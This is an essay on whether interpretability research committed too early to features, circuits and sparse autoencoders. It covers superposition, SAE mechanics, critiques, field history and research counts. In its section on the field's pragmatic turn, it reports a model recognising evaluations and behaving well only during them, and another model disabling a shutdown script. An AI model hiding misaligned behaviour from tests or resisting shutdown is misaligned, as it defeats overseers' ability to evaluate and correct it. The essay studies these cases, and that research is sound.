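# Did the features-and-circuits framing narrow mechanistic interpretability too early?

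## What the framing claims and what "too early" would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal workings. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, so the people who build a network do not choose, and usually do not know, how it turns inputs into outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining this into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them.

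The dispute over features and circuits is about which parts researchers should divide a neural network into. From 2020 most of them came to describe a network's workings as "features" joined into "circuits", and from 2023 they looked for features mainly with one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Critics argue that researchers settled on this framing before they had the evidence to justify it.

### Neurons, directions and circuits

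A network processes an input in layers, and the list of numbers it holds at each layer is called that layer's activation. In many layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, 512 numbers define an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where the mixture contains only that neuron.

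Some neurons stand for roughly one thing, while others stand for several. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that fire for curved edges at a particular angle, but it also has one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a computation much harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

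Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed a way to proceed regardless. They made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks (universality).

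Their best evidence for features came from the curve detectors. When they rotated images, one detector stopped firing as the next in the family started. They also read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, then implemented it in hand-set weights, and the resulting units largely mimicked the originals. The circuits they described include a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. They admitted that they had only anecdotes for universality, mostly about low-level visual features, and added that circuits research could survive if the claim turned out false.

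Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on an early statement of cell theory by Theodor Schwann, whose third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice about useful ways to look at networks, which makes the claims harder to judge, because advice can be good even when the description behind it is imprecise.

### Superposition

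In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough to show the effect completely. Its input x is five numbers, each representing a feature. Each number is zero with some probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and then estimates the originals with x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes errors in these estimates, more heavily for features that the experimenters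 marked as important.

When all features are active all the time, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it keeps all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In an idealised pentagon, five features are represented by arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, about 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, and about −0.81 along the two far ones. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative bias b can suppress the 0.31s. But if two features whose arrows lie 144 degrees apart are both active with value 1, their sum points along the arrow between them. Recovery then fails, because the reading is about 0.62 for the inactive feature in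 the middle and only 0.19 for each active one. At 90% sparsity, though, two or more of the five features are active on only about 8% of inputs, and the network does better with occasional failures of this kind than it would by discarding three features.

The pentagon also explains polysemantic neurons. If the two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes, at least four of the five features contribute to each neuron.

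High-dimensional spaces let a network represent many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which every feature would have its own neuron. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They also considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, but thought it important not to "prematurely attach to a definition".

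### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie in superposition, looking at neurons will not reveal them, and neither will older statistical methods that can find no more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study in order to find a larger set of directions. They begin by running the model over a great deal of text and recording the activation x at one layer, again and again. The encoder then turns each activation into a much longer list h:

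h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

Here b_D is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts from every activation. The matrix W_E has one row for each unit of the SAE, and each row measures how far the activation extends along one learned direction. The vector b_E shifts the point at which a unit switches on, and f is usually the ReLU or a relative of it, so that any unit below its threshold outputs exactly zero. These units are the SAE's latents. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

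x' = W_D h + b_D

Each column of W_D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by the value of its latent, adds up the results and restores the offset. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following quantity small, on average over all the recorded activations:

‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ |h_i|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total latent activity. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. With λ at zero, an SAE with more latents than the activation has dimensions could copy its input and explain nothing. With λ very high, nearly all latents would stay off and the reconstruction would be poor. Training could also lower the penalty without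 making the latents sparser, by shrinking every h_i and lengthening the matching column of W_D to compensate. Fixing the columns at length one prevents this, as does multiplying each |h_i| by the length of its column.

After training, researchers collect the texts on which a given latent is most active, and a person or a language model writes a label for it. They can also set the latent to a chosen value, feed the altered activation back into the model and see how the output changes. The training objective doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful or how the model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues considered the second omission useful, because effects on the model's output could then serve as a partly independent check on the latents. It also means that an SAE can do well on its training objective while splitting an activation into components the model does not use.

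Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents and judged the typical latent in it interpretable. They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up when the neurons stayed polysemantic anyway. They explain this with a toy case that has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.82, and if it fires for either of two, the loss falls to about 0.69. So a neuron can acquire several meanings without superposition, because firing for more than one feature can lower the loss. They declared themselves agnostic about whether models really consist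 of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in separate models as a hint that models do consist of them.

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer. On a typical word or word fragment, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One latent was active on both text mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained without images. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

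Templeton and colleagues wrote that dictionary learning is the natural approach given the hypotheses that features are directions and that they lie in superposition. They also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture what the model computes.

### Assumptions that travel together

An SAE builds in at least five assumptions, more than the one or two that the sentence "networks represent features as directions, in superposition" suggests. Any of them could fail while the others hold.

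The best-known claim is that features are directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that this claim has two parts. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that one can read a feature's value back, to within a small error, by measuring the activation along a single direction. Elhage and colleagues treated the second as a consequence of the first, but it is a stronger requirement. For a layer that must hold m features, with at most k active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any decoding procedure is allowed, but the number needed grows roughly with the square of k if decoding must be linear. Superposition is possible in both cases, since m can still be exponentially larger than the number of neurons.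 But the direction used to write a feature into the activation need not be the best one for reading it out, so it is not obvious which of an SAE's two matrices, if either, holds the "true" direction.

Using an SAE also means assuming that each feature is one-dimensional, because each latent has a single activation value and a single decoder column. A cyclical quantity such as the month of the year fits more naturally on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues consider the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis refuted, and proponents have since restated it without that requirement.

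The framing also assumes that features are atomic, so they do not break down into smaller ones, and that an activation is just an unordered collection of them. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives an example with coloured shapes. A model might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions and combine them as needed. An SAE with spare latents could instead learn nine, one for each combination, which would make its catalogue of features more detailed but less faithful to the model. The opposite risk is recording too little structure, since a collection containing red, blue, circle and square does not show which shape is red. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) questions the "bag of features" picture for this reason, noting that most computer programs rely on data structures far more intricate than bags.

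The sparsity assumption is partly a claim about the world. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head, so features of that kind are rarely active. SAE training also relies on the assumption that, of the many ways to split an activation, the sparser ones are easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this holds when the pressure towards sparsity is strong.

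The last assumption is that each feature has a meaning a person can state. Smith calls this monosemanticity and points out that it does not follow from the other assumptions. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. A network could store such a counter as a direction, but nobody would identify it by reading the texts on which it is active, because it corresponds to nothing in them. Elhage and colleagues had allowed for something similar when they declined to define features as human concepts. A model that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may rely on chemical structures that no chemist has yet described.

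### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Smith distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, accepts the weak form and argues against the strong one.

The quantifier affects both what evidence each form needs and what each form can be used for. One well-tested direction for one concept supports the weak form, and a thousand support it very well. They give much less support to the strong form, because researchers found them with methods that look for directions and would miss anything else. The weak form is enough for checking whether a model contains a representation of flattery, provided flattery is one of the concepts it covers. Certifying a model as safe by listing all its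 features and finding none that are dangerous requires the strong form. It also requires monosemanticity, because a feature that researchers can't interpret can't be ruled out as dangerous.

The strong form is also hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation counts as linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that even some non-linear representations look linear if one allows more exotic features. A defender can therefore answer many counterexamples by redescribing them. Each redescription makes the hypothesis less useful, though, because a hypothesis that fits any finding gives no guidance on which tool to build.

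### Three claims inside one charge

To say that the field narrowed too early is to claim that it converged on one framing, that this was a mistake, and that the mistake set the field back. The charge holds only if all three claims are true, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether the field converged can be checked against the record of how researchers divided their papers, staff and money among approaches, when that division changed, and whether programmes with other starting points kept going. It also matters what researchers converged on. They can share the word "feature" and little else; Sharkey and colleagues observe that satisfying formal definitions of it remain elusive. Agreement that an SAE is the way to find features would exclude far more approaches than agreement on vocabulary, which excludes very few.

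Error means that the shared assumptions were wrong in ways that mattered, since scientists work productively with assumptions they know to be false. If an SAE breaks a circle of months into a dozen separate latents, but a researcher using those latents still predicts correctly what the model will do, the assumption of one-dimensional features has done no harm. If an auditor relying on the same dictionary declares a model free of a dangerous tendency that it has, the failure is serious. The evidence for error includes tests on networks built with a known right answer, measurements of how trained models arrange what they represent, and comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods on the same task. This evidence is hard to tie to any single assumption. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for a model's refusal of harmful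 requests, while SAEs trained on chat-style text had them, so the fault lay in the training data and not in the idea that refusal is a direction.

Whether the framing narrowed the field too early depends on what researchers could have known when they committed to it and how they responded as contrary results came in. A refutation from 2026 does not by itself make a decision from 2023 unreasonable.

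The claim that narrowing early did harm is the hardest to establish, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Any harm also has to be weighed against the benefits of agreement. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, with no consensus on its objects, its methods or how to judge results, and noted that researchers in such a field struggle to be productive. When researchers agree on a framing, they can share tools and check each other's work, and they can also find its faults sooner because many of them are testing it. The most informative evidence is therefore the history of the alternatives. The charge would be stronger if researchers had proposed a method by 2023, neglected it, and later found that it beat SAEs at a task both were meant for. It would be weaker if a better method grew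 out of the specific failures of SAEs, because the work on SAEs would then have helped produce that method.

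## How far the field converged, and why

Two participants who now develop competing methods have described how the field came to rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, helped introduce SAEs to the field in 2022 and has since moved to parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. He describes a framing much older than the field. Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford University, works on causal methods, which test what a part of a network does by replacing its activations with those from another input. He describes a rush that lasted about ten months.

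### An inherited framing

Olah and colleagues had called interpretability a field without a paradigm. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field took its paradigm, including nearly all its concepts, methods and standards, from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that representations can be added on top of one another.

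The methods are old too. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what neurons do by finding what makes them fire, much as researchers now label an SAE latent from the texts that activate it most. Neuroscientists burn or cool brain tissue to learn what it does, and interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network for the same reason. Sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on vision.

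Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many in deep learning doubted that networks contained interpretable structure, so finding any was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis, although neuroscientists had known of similar neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, and researchers soon adopted SAEs. Sharkey dates its crisis to 2025, after researchers had accumulated problems they could not solve within the framing, starting with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. In Sharkey's view, Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, published that March, finally brought on the crisis.

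If this is right, the field was narrow from the start rather than narrowing in 2020. That partly weakens the charge that it narrowed too early, because researchers had already used the framing for decades. But Sharkey also thinks that computational neuroscience has made rather little progress with it, which is a reason to examine the framing before adopting it.

The classification is loose. Sharkey grants that anyone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. A commenter with a background in neuroscience added that nearly every experimental science works by increasing or decreasing variables, so the field's use of ablation is weak evidence that it descends from neuroscience in particular.

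### Ten months of sparse autoencoders

Potts discusses a shorter period, from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. It began when Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that it had steered with an SAE to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation, and it ended when Google DeepMind published its negative results. Potts says that in those months people used "mechanistic interpretability" to mean only SAEs, and many junior researchers could not imagine another approach.

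Potts already held this view on 5 August 2024, when he wrote publicly that the convergence seemed premature because SAEs had no record of empirical successes that would justify favouring them over everything else. The bridge demonstration, for instance, did not compare steering with prompting the model to talk about the bridge. He also thinks the theory was too weak to make up for the missing evidence, since many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well and equally sparsely. He concludes that the reasonable response at the time was to spread effort over several methods.

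Potts also makes the more serious charge that negative evaluations were given little weight until influential SAE researchers began to publish their own, and that opinion then swung too far the other way. A field that judges evidence by who produced it will be slow to correct its mistakes. The dates make the charge hard to test. AxBench, a benchmark from Potts's own group on which SAEs did badly, came out in January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement. Outsiders may have been ignored during those two months, or the insiders may have been finishing their own experiments. At least some insiders did listen to critics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind thanked Potts and several others for making many of its points first and influencing the team's thinking.

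The same document supports Potts's account of how large the commitment was. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and says it later gave them lower priority because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

### What the counts show

All the evidence above is testimony, and numbers would be better. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) provides some, based on papers and blog posts from that year. Its website lists 202 outputs in 14 groups under *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, and the review estimates how many people work full-time in some of the groups. The staff estimate for pragmatic work in the table below comes from another page on that site, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

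| Group | Outputs, 2025 | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mostly SAEs and their relatives) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering (circuits, weights, algorithms) | 33 | 100–200 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 20–40 |
| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning) | 9 | 10–30 |
| Causal abstractions | 3 | 10–30 |
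| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

Sparse coding accounts for the largest share of output, but that share is only 22%, and reverse engineering has more staff. Arb Research describes sparse coding's funders as "everyone, roughly", which suggests that funders had no strong objection to it but doesn't show how much they spent.

These figures are too rough to settle how far the field converged. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and covered only work related to AI safety. Some outputs appear twice, such as a paper on crosscoders (relatives of SAEs) that is listed under both sparse coding and model diffing. The sparse coding list also includes several papers that criticize SAEs, among them one arguing that they do not find canonical units and another finding that two SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A high count therefore shows that researchers were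 paying attention to SAEs, but not necessarily that they believed in them. Most importantly, the figures are for 2025, and the rush that Potts describes was already over for most of that year, so a comparable count for 2024 would be far more useful.

Spending is even harder to measure, though Potts has estimated the cost of one large project. Gemma Scope is a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models and released in 2024. Its developers reported using over 20% as much computation as was used to train GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Potts assumes chips that can perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second but average half that speed. The job would take about 175,000 chip-hours and cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and storing some 20 pebibytes of them. It is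 also based on 16-bit arithmetic, but Potts believes the team used slower 32-bit arithmetic, so the true cost was probably higher.

That is a lot of money for a university group. Potts argues that the cost undercuts the idea of SAEs as a tool for open-ended exploration, because anyone who suspects that a dictionary has missed something must pay to train another. But the amount is probably no more than a large company spends on one or two researchers in a year. If Arb Research's staff estimates are even roughly right, the field's main expense on SAEs was people's time. Google DeepMind also gave the dictionaries away, so other groups could study them without paying for the training.

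### Why so many made the same choice

The field converged partly because of how researchers entered it and whose work they read. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use, two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical meaning is research that uncovers the causal steps between a network's input and output, and the broad one is any research that looks inside a network. The narrow cultural meaning is work from one particular community, and the broad one is any interpretability research.

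Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. The distinction made sense in computer vision, but when Olah and colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already spent about five years relating those models' behaviour to their neurons, layers and geometry. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023 the newer community mostly shared its work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

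This made it easy to repeat old mistakes. Researchers in the older community had trained many probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from activations, before critics showed that a probe in a poorly designed experiment could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many criticisms of probes also apply to SAEs, including the lack of a built-in test of whether the model uses what the method finds. These criticisms of probes were in print before the first SAE papers on language models, which bears on whether the field narrowed too early. The older community had also worked on sparse coding itself, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven such papers from 2018 to 2023.

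Prestige and money both encouraged convergence. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the community's agenda, and cite 11 follow-ups to Bricken and colleagues from 2024 alone. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers from the older community then began to call their work mechanistic interpretability too, so some of the apparent growth was relabelling. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from that older community, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social media posts, but the publication habits they describe are easy to check.

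Another possible cause is the lack of shared benchmarks. Olah and Adam Jermyn, both of Anthropic, have defended doing research without them, arguing that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore and that benchmarks can push people to polish old ideas when they should be trying new ones. Potts shares some of this worry but thinks the lack of benchmarks is the greater danger, because well-known groups then get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He thinks an unknown researcher whose method wins on a benchmark will probably get a hearing.

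SAE researchers did have a metric, though, and competed to lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Google DeepMind now considers this a major tactical error, because nobody knew what a given improvement meant for any practical use. The team says that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable in general. Benchmarks would have helped only if they had measured something people wanted SAEs to do.

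### When agreement helps and when it harms

Thomas Kuhn thought that agreement made rapid progress possible. In what he called normal science, researchers take a framework for granted and use it to solve puzzles. Puzzles they can't solve accumulate as anomalies, which can eventually lead to a crisis and a new framework. The early history of SAEs fits the productive part of this pattern. The usual sparsity penalty makes latents' activations smaller than they should be, a fault called shrinkage. Because so many groups used the same training objective, they soon noticed the fault, and in 2024 several of them published alternatives that reduced it.

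Still, a community can be wrong to put all its effort into one method even if that method is the best, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose that ten researchers working on method A have a 60% chance of solving a problem, while seven would have 55%, since the last few people add little. Three researchers working on method B have a 20% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the group seven to three gives a 64% chance that at least one works. Kitcher also saw that personal ambition can help spread researchers across methods. When all ten work on A, each has a 6% chance of being the one who solves the problem, while each of three people working on B would have nearly 7%, so some have a reason to switch. That incentive disappears if people are rewarded for joining the popular programme whether or not it succeeds, which is roughly the situation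 Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how sharing results can lead a community to settle on the worse of two methods. In a simplified example, ten laboratories know that an established method solves half of all test problems. A new method solves 60%, but nobody knows this yet. One laboratory tries the new method on five problems and tells the others the result. There is a 32% chance that it solves two or fewer, which makes the new method look worse than the old one. If all ten laboratories then stick with the old method, nobody gathers the evidence that could correct the mistake.

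Now suppose each laboratory tries the new method on five problems before hearing from the others. On average, about three have bad luck and drop it, while seven carry on. The typical laboratory is no more likely to be right than before, but the laboratories no longer all make the same mistake, and the new method stays in use. When they eventually pool their 50 trials, the new method has only about a 6% chance of looking worse.

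In Zollman's simulations, closely connected groups reached agreement faster but were more often wrong. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that this happens mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are close in quality or each trial provides little information. Interpretability in 2024 arguably met that condition, since researchers could not agree on what counted as success.

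But in that example people gave up a good method too soon, whereas the complaint about SAEs is that people overrated them. Overrating a method tends to correct itself, because heavy use produces evidence of the method's faults, provided that researchers measure the right things. If the rush to SAEs did lasting harm, it is more likely because nobody pursued promising alternatives.

### Work outside the rush

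Work on most of the alternatives continued. The 202 outputs from 2025 include 15 on steering models by editing their activations, 14 on how structure develops during training, and 13 on the geometry of representations. Only three are filed under causal abstraction, the approach closest to Potts's own, but Arb Research files related papers by some of the same people under reverse engineering.

Potts's essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical advances that came out of interpretability, including some from this work. Induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern, inspired better designs for a rival type of network called a state space model. Causal abstraction led to better ways of steering language models. These examples show that work on other ideas continued and was useful, but they can't show how much more there would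 have been if fewer people had worked on SAEs.

The field also had a different starting point when it made its choice. In 2022 one group proposed describing networks by polytopes, regions of activation space within which the network behaves linearly, instead of by directions. It is hard to know whether that approach would have justified the same effort. Sharkey has reason to regret the field's choices, but he is cautious about what it lost. When a commenter asked what should follow from his history, he replied that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount, and that their field had since largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of interesting ideas.

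### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for AI safety, picks a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better here than this much simpler technique, despite all the work that had gone into them.

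Another case needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

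The turn is evidence of disappointment, but it doesn't show that features were the wrong unit of analysis. The team stopped treating complete decomposition as the goal, rather than switching to a better way of decomposing networks, and it still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that researchers had not thought to look for. When asked whether reverse-engineering was really overcrowded, the team said it was hard to tell, so even people at the centre of the field were unsure how far it had converged.

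A similar demand came from academia. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues including Saphra and Wiegreffe, proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

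Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that a fix people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails. Gao also argues that the ambitious programme has ways to measure progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favours the new work, because OpenAI trained those models from scratch to be easier to interpret.

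*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a further reply from the same month, argues that each side is right about something important and misses something else. In practice the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind wants reverse-engineering to remain one bet among many, and the programmes Gao recommends differ widely. They include parameter decomposition, training networks with sparse weights, and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks generalize that does not start from circuits.

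## Arguments from theory and constructed counterexamples

In 2024 and early 2025, several researchers challenged the framing without running experiments on large models. They used small invented examples to show that its conclusions do not follow from its evidence. Such an example can prove that a method can fail, but not how often it fails on a real network. These examples are also easy to construct, and the earliest predate the surge of work on SAEs.

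### Knowledge without a stored item

Lewis Smith published *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* in August 2024, in the middle of the ten months that Potts describes. The paper challenges the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The loop counter mentioned earlier is evidence only against the assumption that people can state what each feature means. A network could still store a counter as a direction, so the example doesn't count against the strong form.

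Smith's other main argument is about abilities for which a network stores nothing. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the idea that there is "no computation without representation". Suppose a chess player finds a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player must still find a legal move on that picture, which is the original problem again. Eventually some mechanism must produce legal moves without consulting anything. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that it consists in how the system behaves and is not represented explicitly in any part of it. A network could therefore move knights correctly without any feature for the rule about knights.

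AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, is a starker case. Researchers can read some facts about a position's strength from the network. But if AlphaZero chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep favoured A, the reason may not exist in any part smaller than the whole system. A variable somewhere records that the system chose A, but anyone watching the game could see that from the move. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights, so the example shows only that such a case is possible.

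A model might pursue a goal that none of its features represents, and this possibility is enough to undermine the plan of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. A bacterium behaves as though it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but it does so through many separate responses to its surroundings, none of which represents that goal. A complete and correctly labelled list of what it responds to would have no entry for reproduction. If a language model pursued a harmful goal in the same way, an auditor could read every label in a perfect feature dictionary and miss the goal.

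Labeling a feature can also seem to explain a behavior when the explanation is still missing. Saying that a network recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature" does not explain how it does so. A direction that responds to the letters of the alphabet and one that also depends on grammar might get the same label, although the second would be much harder to explain. This objection applies more to catalogues of latents than to the 2020 proposal by Olah and colleagues, which introduced circuits to explain how a network computes its features and uses them. Smith suspects that even this proposal has the order wrong, and that circuits come first and only sometimes produce explicit features.

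Several readers asked whether the strong hypothesis is testable. A network with no linear features may be hard to distinguish from one whose linear features mean nothing to people. Smith replied that a structure with a clear role in an algorithm would count as evidence against the hypothesis if nobody could usefully break it down into independent one-dimensional directions. One reader thought the non-linear layers of any language model were already a counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but noted that the toy-model picture treats those layers as approximate operations on linear features and the remainder as noise.

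In a later review, Smith decided that the essay had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith now thinks an infinite regress was "likely always fatal" to the version that includes human-readable meanings, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must explain how the feature understands it. That seems too strong, since a researcher can hold that a direction tracks Arabic text, and that later layers use it, without claiming that the direction understands anything. The argument from tacit knowledge is a stronger objection because it applies even to someone who makes only these modest claims about each direction but expects them together to be a complete account of the model.

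### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepts that models have features but questions whether decomposing one layer's activations in isolation can find them. It distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in the recorded numbers, from features of the model, which are the quantities the model's own computations use. The post gives four cases in which the two differ.

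One constructed counterexample involves a model that takes two numbers, x and y, as input. All its inputs lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. Because the activations are computed from the inputs, they follow a curve too. An SAE would find latents for segments of that curve. These latents would describe the data accurately but correspond to nothing the model does. Text contains more regularities than any finite model can learn to use, so many that the model doesn't use could show up in its activations in the same way.

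In another case, the activations move along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, each for one tiny stretch. The model's later layers might use only 100 directions, which represent most of the curve coarsely but a few important stretches finely. Both dictionaries are sparse and describe the same curve, but they would share few entries.

The post also considers by-products of computation. Suppose a layer of ten neurons approximates x², and the next layer reads one weighted sum of the ten. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters to the next layer, but nothing about decomposing the activations favors that direction. In a four-neuron version that is easy to check by hand, the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), and the next layer adds them with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. For whole numbers from −2 to 2, the sum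 is exactly x². An input of 2 gives the activation (2, 0, 1, 0), and an input of −2 gives (0, 2, 0, 1). Positive and negative inputs never activate the same neuron, so a sparse dictionary would naturally give them separate latents. Those latents would be easy to label, but the next layer computes 4 from both inputs and doesn't use the sign.

With so few neurons, the important direction is easy to spot in the output weights. It would be much harder to spot in the post's larger version, where a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions in superposition, using ten neurons for each.

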